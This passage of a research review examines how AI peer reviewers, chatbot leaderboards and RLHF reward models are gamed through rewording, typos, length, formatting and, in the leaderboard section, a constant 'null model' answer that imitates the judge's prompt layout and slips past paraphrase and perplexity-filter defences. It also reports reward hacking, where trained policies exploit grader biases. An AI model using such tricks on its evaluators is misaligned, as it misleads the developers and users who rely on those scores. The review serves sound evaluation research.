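| Nothing; the model reviewed the same paper again | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Reword, strict prompt | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Reword, default prompt | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Fabricate evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |

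The first row is the baseline for the others. With no editing, 27 percent of papers got a higher score the second time, because Qwen's scores are unstable. When it reviewed each paper three times with this prompt, at least one score differed for 79 percent of papers. Compared with no editing, strict rewording added about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and took about six from the share whose scores fell.

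Cohen's d expresses the average change in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The strict-prompt result was still significant (p < .001) because the test statistic is roughly d × √n, here 0.20 × √984, or about 6.3. With 25 papers, the statistic would have been about 1, too small to distinguish the effect from chance. The effect was larger, at 0.32, for papers that human reviewers had helped to reject. Neither the default prompt nor fabrication produced a result that met the researchers' threshold of p < .001 across the full sample.

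The strict and default prompts are more similar than their names suggest. As published, both forbid new experiments and changes to the paper's core meaning. The strict prompt includes instructions to improve clarity and answer the reviewer's questions, while the default prompt includes an instruction to "game" the review. The strict prompt raised scores more, so it is harder to dismiss the whole gain as exploitation.

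In the fabrication condition, the prompt invited the editor to invent results, baselines and citations. Hatzel and colleagues expected large gains, but the effect was small, though significant for rejected papers, at 0.24. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run and seldom altered the reported numbers. The researchers suggest that the additions contradicted other parts of the papers, or that the model's safety training held it back. The result is poor evidence that AI reviewers can detect fraud, because a careful human forger would make the whole paper consistent.

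Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether their edits would work on a different reviewer. In Baumann and colleagues' study, papers rewritten by GPT models tended to get higher scores from both GPT reviewers and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the gains were usually smaller with Claude.

### Typos, synonyms and biblical prose

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried changes that nobody would make to improve a paper. They asked a model to review a paper, found the passages whose wording the review echoed, and altered those passages in many ways to find the version that scored highest. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. Thirty-one graduate students also tried to pick the altered paper from a pair and to find the altered paragraph in a single paper.

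| Change | Success rate across the four models | Picked the altered paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 81–91% | 62% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation | 77–87% | 88% | 69% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 85–92% | 63% | 26% |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 71–90% | 50% | 8% |
| Sentences in the style of the Bible | 82–92% | 73% | 21% |

The last two columns appear to count only students who gave an answer, so some of the percentages are based on few answers. For BERT-Attack, 72 percent of students said they couldn't tell which paper was altered, and the rest did no better than guessing. Misspellings were easy to find once students knew to look for them, but a real reviewer wouldn't be warned and would probably take them for ordinary typos.

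The success rates are less alarming than they sound, because an attack needed to raise a paper's total score by only one point to succeed. The models scored eight aspects of each paper from 1 to 10, for a maximum of 80 points. The average gain was 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 per aspect. Lin and colleagues also kept the best result from an average of 25 to 69 queries per paper, so lucky scores counted as successes. If a change with no real effect had a 5 percent chance of gaining a point by luck, 50 independent tries would produce at least one success 92 percent of the time. Scoring the unchanged paper just as often and keeping its best score would show how much of the gain came from the alterations.

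Some alterations also changed what the paper said. In one published example, TextFooler only made the wording odd by changing "the model" to "the paragon", but BERT-Attack reversed the meaning by changing "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

### Clearer writing or exploitation

If a misspelling reliably raises a paper's score, the gain is undeserved because the paper is no better. Rewording is harder to judge because it can make a paper clearer, which reviewers should reward. It is exploitation only if the score rises without a matching rise in quality. ICML itself encouraged authors to revise their papers in response to AI feedback, which it provided on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline, according to its retrospective.

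Baumann and colleagues answer that their rewrites added no experiments and targeted the AI reviewer's preferences. But an edit meant to please a model can also help a human reader. Their other evidence is a rise in emphatic words such as "robust" and cautious ones such as "may". Emphatic words add nothing to the science, but "may" can make an overconfident claim more accurate.

The individual scores and comments in a review can reveal more than the total score. In a case from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), changes to presentation alone raised a paper's score from 3 to 6 out of 10. The AI reviewer first criticised the use of "only two datasets", but after the author described the same datasets as "complementary data regimes", it repeated that phrase as a strength. Better writing can justify a higher mark for clarity, and also for soundness if the reviewer had misunderstood the method.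 In this case, the first review had already stated the number of datasets correctly, so the new wording did not correct a misunderstanding on that point.

A larger experiment, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), compared 120 papers with 4,080 rewrites and found that the effect of a rewrite depended on the reviewing model. This suggests that different models favor different styles, though some may just be better at detecting clear writing. Low initial scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, but unstable scoring would produce this pattern even without rewriting. Stricter reviewing lowered overall scores by an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently weaken the effect of rewriting.

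Model preferences may also affect honest authors. *LLM-REVal* (2025) matched papers about the limitations of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same score from human reviewers. Three AI reviewers all scored the papers about limitations lower.

Human reviews of both versions of each paper would settle most of the question. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to the original or the edited version, without telling them which they had, and get AI scores for both. With all scores on a common scale,

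exploitation = (AI score of edited − AI score of original) − (human score of edited − human score of original).

The edits would count as improvements by the reviewers' own standard if people raised their scores as much as the AI did, and as exploitation if only the AI scores rose. Scoring clarity and soundness separately would help, because confident wording can sway people too.

Such a study would need many reviewers because human scores are noisy. Those scores have a correlation of 0.26, so the study would need about 290 papers, with one human review of each version, to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting an average rise of 0.2 standard deviations. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. NeurIPS already has willing authors and reviewers for its 2026 experiment, but that experiment varies the help reviewers get, not the paper's wording.

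## Chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by how often a judge, either a person or a language model depending on the leaderboard, prefers their answers to another model's. A high rank is good publicity. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using one leaderboard's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. A developer can change the style of all of a chatbot's answers at once, through training or a single line of instructions, whereas an author who wants to please an AI reviewer has to rewrite each paper.

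### How the rankings work

Researchers from UC Berkeley and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. They ran it under the name LMSYS and later LMArena, and the site is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and chooses the better one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

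Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Reward models also use it, but they score each answer separately, while Arena gives each chatbot a single score. The scale is like that of chess ratings, and a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the decisive votes between them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with experts' judgments.

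A new model can take weeks or months to collect enough votes. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from Stanford, is much faster because a language model does the judging. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answer. The judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline model scores 50 percent against itself.

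AlpacaEval's creators randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data had shown a similar preference for longer answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) reproduces figures showing that GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68 percent of the time and people 64 percent. Neither figure proves a bias, since the longer answer may often have been better. The comparison also holds only for answers that nobody had written to please the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports that once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

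### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

Dubois and colleagues measured the problem by adding one sentence to the tested models' instructions. It asked either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still gave all the necessary information. They then scored the answers with the original win rate and with a length-controlled version:

| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
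|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
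| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, length-controlled | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

On the original measure, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3 percent of the time just by being told to give more detail.

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. To obtain it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

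log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + φ · tanh(d) + instruction term.

The model term represents how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so additional text matters less as the difference grows. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on the tested model.

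Setting d to zero in the fitted regression removes the length term. The new win rate is the average of the resulting predictions for the 805 instructions. Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.8. The regression then predicts a 60 percent chance of winning at the answer's actual length and a 40 percent chance if both answers were equally long.

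The correction made win rates less sensitive to instructions about length, but much more so for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now varied by about 10 percentage points between the concise and verbose instructions, instead of 41, and Mixtral's barely varied. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from the verbose instruction, compared with 15 before. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a request for detail can make an answer more useful as well as longer.

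The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models with long answers fell 8 places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from .94 to .98 over 38 models, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .07). Arena was not yet correcting its votes for style, so the closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had been rewarding length more than human voters did.

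Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut the answers that were going to lose anyway to a few characters and leave the best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict that the model would do well at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, and a simple version of the length correction raised the win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the evidence for a length effect is strong. This reduced the win rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the original.

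### A model that gives every question the same answer

Zheng and colleagues tested how far cheating could go with a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the question. A person would never prefer such an answer to a relevant one. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto, which compares answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4, and MT-Bench, which marks answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The table compares the null model with the best verified results in October 2024:

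| Benchmark | Best verified model | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT write persuasive texts that described themselves as accurate, relevant and well organised. Used as answers on AlpacaEval, these texts won less than 1 percent of the time. A confident tone therefore did almost nothing for an irrelevant answer, though it might still help one that addresses the question.

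The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge treated an invented comparison as the real one. This is closer to hiding instructions in exam answers and research papers than to padding an essay. For the optimised version, the researchers added an opening string of tokens and repeatedly changed it at random, keeping changes that improved the result. They did this on public questions from another dataset, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped the attack.

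One surface feature, length, did contribute to the null model's score on AlpacaEval. The benchmark applies a length correction to stop long answers from winning undeservedly. Because the null model's text was short, the correction raised the handwritten version's win rate from 59.5 to 76.8 percent and the optimised version's from 76.9 to 86.5 percent, even though the text had no relevant content.

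The handwritten text hardly worked on two smaller judges from Meta's Llama 3 family, winning 2.9 percent of the time with one and 0.4 percent with the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these judges were worse at following instructions and so harder to mislead. This explanation would fit what Li and colleagues later found with models that grade student answers. Optimising the text against each judge raised both win rates to about 95 percent.

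Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences. The first kept the judge's real prompt secret and published only paraphrases of it. With the smaller Llama model as judge, text optimised on the paraphrases still won 92.1 percent of the time under the real prompt. The second was a filter that measured how unlikely each stretch of 32 tokens was according to GPT-2, an early language model. They set its threshold just high enough to let through all of GPT-4 Turbo's genuine answers. The handwritten text passed the filter because it consisted of ordinary, readable phrases.

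Anyone who read the null model's answers would have noticed the fraud at once. But the researchers point out that a cheater could append such text to genuine answers, and that a language model could write a less conspicuous version. The judges they tested are now obsolete, so the win rates don't show how easily current judges can be fooled.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Formatting can influence human voters, even though they are not vulnerable to fake prompt layouts. In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked among the best models in Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' commentary *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on reading some of the comparisons, pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. It also found that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

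LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction similar to AlpacaEval's. It adds four style features to the regression that produces the scores:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ1·length + γ2·lists + γ3·headers + γ4·bold.

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a length difference of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths. The regression estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each.

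Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would win about 56 percent of the time. Without length in the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

Even such modest effects changed the ranking, since many models had similar scores:

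| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A model's change in rank depends on both the weights given to style features and how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length, but eight when it controlled for formatting. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first.

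LMSYS acknowledges that the style weights may not measure the effect of style alone, because the answers also differ in many other ways. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give answers that are both longer and more often correct. The regression could then attribute votes to length that were really due to the reasoning, and style control would wrongly discount them. Style control could also overrate a model that refuses requests, because refusals are short and the regression may attribute some of the lost votes to brevity. LMSYS proposed separating these effects with randomised trials in which researchers would deliberately vary length or formatting.

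### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison quotes, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the downloadable one. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It faulted Meta for not saying plainly that the company had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its rules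 and test the released version.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions of its models, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers couldn't tell from either that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

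Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version entered the ranking in 32nd place. Meta attributed the experimental version's success to tuning it for conversation. The 30-place difference is strong evidence that tuning for voters improves a model's rank. It does not isolate the effect of length and emoticons, because the tuning may also have made the answers more helpful.

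Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, criticised Arena for letting some developers test models privately and choose which scores to publish. Keeping the best of several scores rewards luck. If ten equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, private testing also lets a developer find the style that voters like. Unlike a lucky score, that gain would persist as new votes came in.

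### Whether people truly prefer long answers

Arena wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because good formatting and prose help a chatbot communicate. If the leaderboard is meant to measure what visitors like, a model that wins votes with clear headings has earned them, and style control makes the ranking worse by removing part of what it was meant to measure. People who compare reward-model training data find a similar preference for lists and bold text.

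This reply is convincing for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot, but many readers use the leaderboard to find the most capable or reliable model. Voters often cannot check whether an answer is correct, so its appearance can influence their votes more than they would want. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and AI judges deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors, though few people would knowingly choose a false answer over a brief one. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality.

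Arena now offers an optional ranking that counts factual accuracy as well as votes. An AI system extracts the checkable claims from both answers, searches the web and estimates the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and these results have a default weight of 25 percent in the regression. After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' accuracy and their popularity. Most of the top models lost points as the weight on accuracy increased.

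This addresses the concern about errors more directly than style control does, since it leaves models free to format their answers well. But it can also be exploited through padding. An answer with one true and one false claim averages about 50 percent, and adding eight obvious truths raises the average to 90 percent without correcting the error. Voters might object to the padding, or they might like the longer answer.

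### Style and leaderboard rules in 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, according to its description of its public data. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled version as the default for text. For search, the default since August 2025 has been the ranking without style control, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study the difference, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

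The list of possible corrections has also grown. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the style features. In May 2026 Arena introduced two corrections for a new type of comparison that begins partway through a conversation. One adjusts for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier answers. Each correction covers only a feature that someone has thought to measure, so a developer can still gain from a style the regression leaves out.

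The rules are stricter than they were when Meta entered Llama 4. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires developers who want a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions privately and choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question. Those instructions can ask for more detail, and a similar request raised win rates on AlpacaEval.

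Since July 2026, Arena has also published provisional scores from a reward model trained on millions of its votes. Arena labels these scores as automatic and updates them when enough people have voted. When Arena tested the reward model on chatbots released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. The test shows that the reward model predicts votes on new chatbots well, but not how it would respond to a chatbot trained specifically to score highly on it.

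## Length and formatting in reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to change how a chatbot writes. A grader scores the chatbot's answers throughout training, so extra reward for long answers or lists can teach the chatbot to favor them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

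### How training amplifies a preference

RLHF usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions because its developers trained it to imitate good answers. After fitting a reward model to annotators' choices, they train the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, taken over the policy's own answers. If the policy stops producing half of the starting model's output and produces the rest twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The weight β determines how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving further away.

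A feature enters the reward when developers fit the reward model to annotators' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices, with the presence of a list as its only input, would give lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. As with long words in Page's regression, the bonus is the same whether lists improve answers or merely accompany better ones.

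The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the starting model uses lists in 30 percent of its answers and that nothing else affects the reward. The 0.64-point bonus then has these effects:

| Penalty weight β | Answers with lists after training |
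|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Annotators chose the list about two times in three, but with a weak penalty the optimal policy uses one nearly every time, because the objective favours the highest-scoring answers rather than matching the annotators' proportions. Real training only approximates this optimum, and real rewards depend on much more than whether an answer uses a list.

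Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If a share p of the starting model's answers has some feature, the optimal policy changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / Z,

where m1 and m0 are the averages of e^(r/β) for answers with and without the feature, and Z is the average for all answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when m1 is larger than m0. If the starting model almost never uses the feature, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

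Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on agreement with users' mistakes. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the user's false belief than to answers that corrected it. Selecting answers by reward made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model to select answers without any further training. The starting model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. In the extreme case where every answer with a list outscored every answer without one, a model that uses lists in 30 percent of its answers would return a list 94 percent of the time with n = 8, because only 0.7^8, or 6 percent, of the batches would contain no list.

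### How much of the reward gain came from length

Researchers had already noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement the added length accounted for. They trained Llama-7B models, now obsolete, in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model was prompted to write one better answer and one worse answer.

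To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, one study sorted answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens each and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, estimates how much of the reward gain does not come from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
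| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against the starting model, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, length explained 98 percent of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47 percent on Stack and 73 percent on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and length explained 85 percent of the gain.

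For the length-only result, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The formula takes no account of what the answer says, yet the resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

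The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and they may have been biased towards longer answers. That bias cannot fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the policy trained for length won 56 percent of the time with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight ordinary answers won only 48 percent with an average of 141 tokens.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the policies rewarded only for length improved because of the KL penalty. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty, and a policy may score higher by adding description instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policies won only 53 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD, although the result on Stack hardly changed. Some of the longer answers may therefore have been better. The experiment is stronger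 evidence that the learned reward taught policies little beyond length than that those policies did not really improve.

The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the preference labels in 56 percent of WebGPT pairs, 60 percent of Stack pairs and 63 percent of RLCD pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

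The researchers looked for the cause by tracking how the reward models scored each pair during training. The models never became confident about most pairs. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when annotators had preferred the shorter one. The models seem to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, while the differences in the remaining pairs were too subtle for them to learn.

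None of the remedies that Singhal and colleagues tried worked in every setting. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the new policy won only 45 percent of comparisons with the standard one. The best result came from Stack, where they discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard policy 57 percent of the time. The same balancing barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length on RLCD.

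Excessive length remains a problem for newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call it a persistent flaw of reinforcement learning and distinguish two causes. In RLHF, policies exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers. In tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, policies write longer reasoning because it slightly raises their chance of being right. This wastes computing time but isn't exploitation, because the extra reward comes from correct answers.

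### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied formatting, which a policy can change even more easily than length. They first counted formatting features in existing comparisons. In nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of preferred answers and 4.5 percent of rejected ones, while lists appeared in 39 percent and 32 percent. The difference in bold text was much larger in comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, at 43 percent against 17 percent.

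Those counts don't isolate the effect of formatting, since models that use bold text may also write better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers that contained a feature, removed it and left the rest of the text unchanged. A grader indifferent to the feature would choose the original version about half the time. They tested 200 pairs for each feature:

| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
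|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90% | 71–76% | 87% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias are reward models built on Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists is a range because the paper's summary and detailed results disagree slightly. A policy can also exploit a grader whose figure is well below 50 percent, for example by deleting emojis to raise its FsfairX score.

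A small difference in the training data can be enough to give a reward model a strong formatting preference, as the FsfairX results show. Emojis appeared in 0.49 percent of the preferred answers in its training data and 0.61 percent of the rejected ones, and FsfairX scored the version without emojis higher 85 percent of the time. Bold text appeared in 2.4 percent of preferred answers and 1.7 percent of rejected ones, and FsfairX scored the bold version higher 96 percent of the time. Both preferences match the direction of the difference in the data, though other properties of the data may have contributed.

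To test this link directly, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain one. They trained a new reward model on each mixture and measured how often it chose the formatted version:

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
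| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs. These pairs probably had so much influence because the two answers in each differed only in formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them. It probably also mattered that no other pair in the dataset contradicted them. In ordinary data, formatted answers sometimes lose, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

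The next experiments tested whether such biases affect the chatbot's answers. The researchers used a reward model trained on data in which 0.7 percent of pairs were biased toward bold text and 1.4 percent toward lists. Under best-of-n sampling from Llama 3, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8 percent with one candidate to 51.9 percent with 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. These increases are modest because best-of-n sampling is limited to answers that Llama 3 already writes, and the reward also depends on content.

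Training had a larger effect. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text and compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers instead of individual scores. For DPO, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the biased reward model picked the best and the worst.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
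|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO on the starting model's answers | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds, with new answers each round | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The first two training methods used the same number of prompts, so the difference between them comes from when the policy wrote its answers. In the repeated version, each round builds on the formatting that the previous round added.

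The length-controlled win rate of the policy trained in three rounds also rose from 10 to 33 percent on AlpacaEval. It is hard to tell how much of that gain is real, because the judge is a version of GPT-4 and the benchmark corrects for length but not for bold text. The policy's score on a school mathematics test, which formatting cannot influence, rose only from 76.9 to 80.5 percent.

### Where reward models and people disagree

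A reward model that scores lists highly may just reflect its users' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the same altered answers that the models scored. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, which they define as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, prevents the general effects of rewriting from distorting the result. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same data.

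On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

Lists were the exception because people chose them about as often as the reward models did. The models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, their strongest preference in the study, but disagreed with people on only 12.6 percent of pairs. They chose the longer version just 60.1 percent of the time but disagreed with people far more about length. A strong preference is therefore poor evidence of a flaw unless someone has checked what readers want. The readers in this test saw short questions and single answers, so they may have liked lists more than people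 who see them in every reply do.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, so that the answer with the feature always lost. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, while their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

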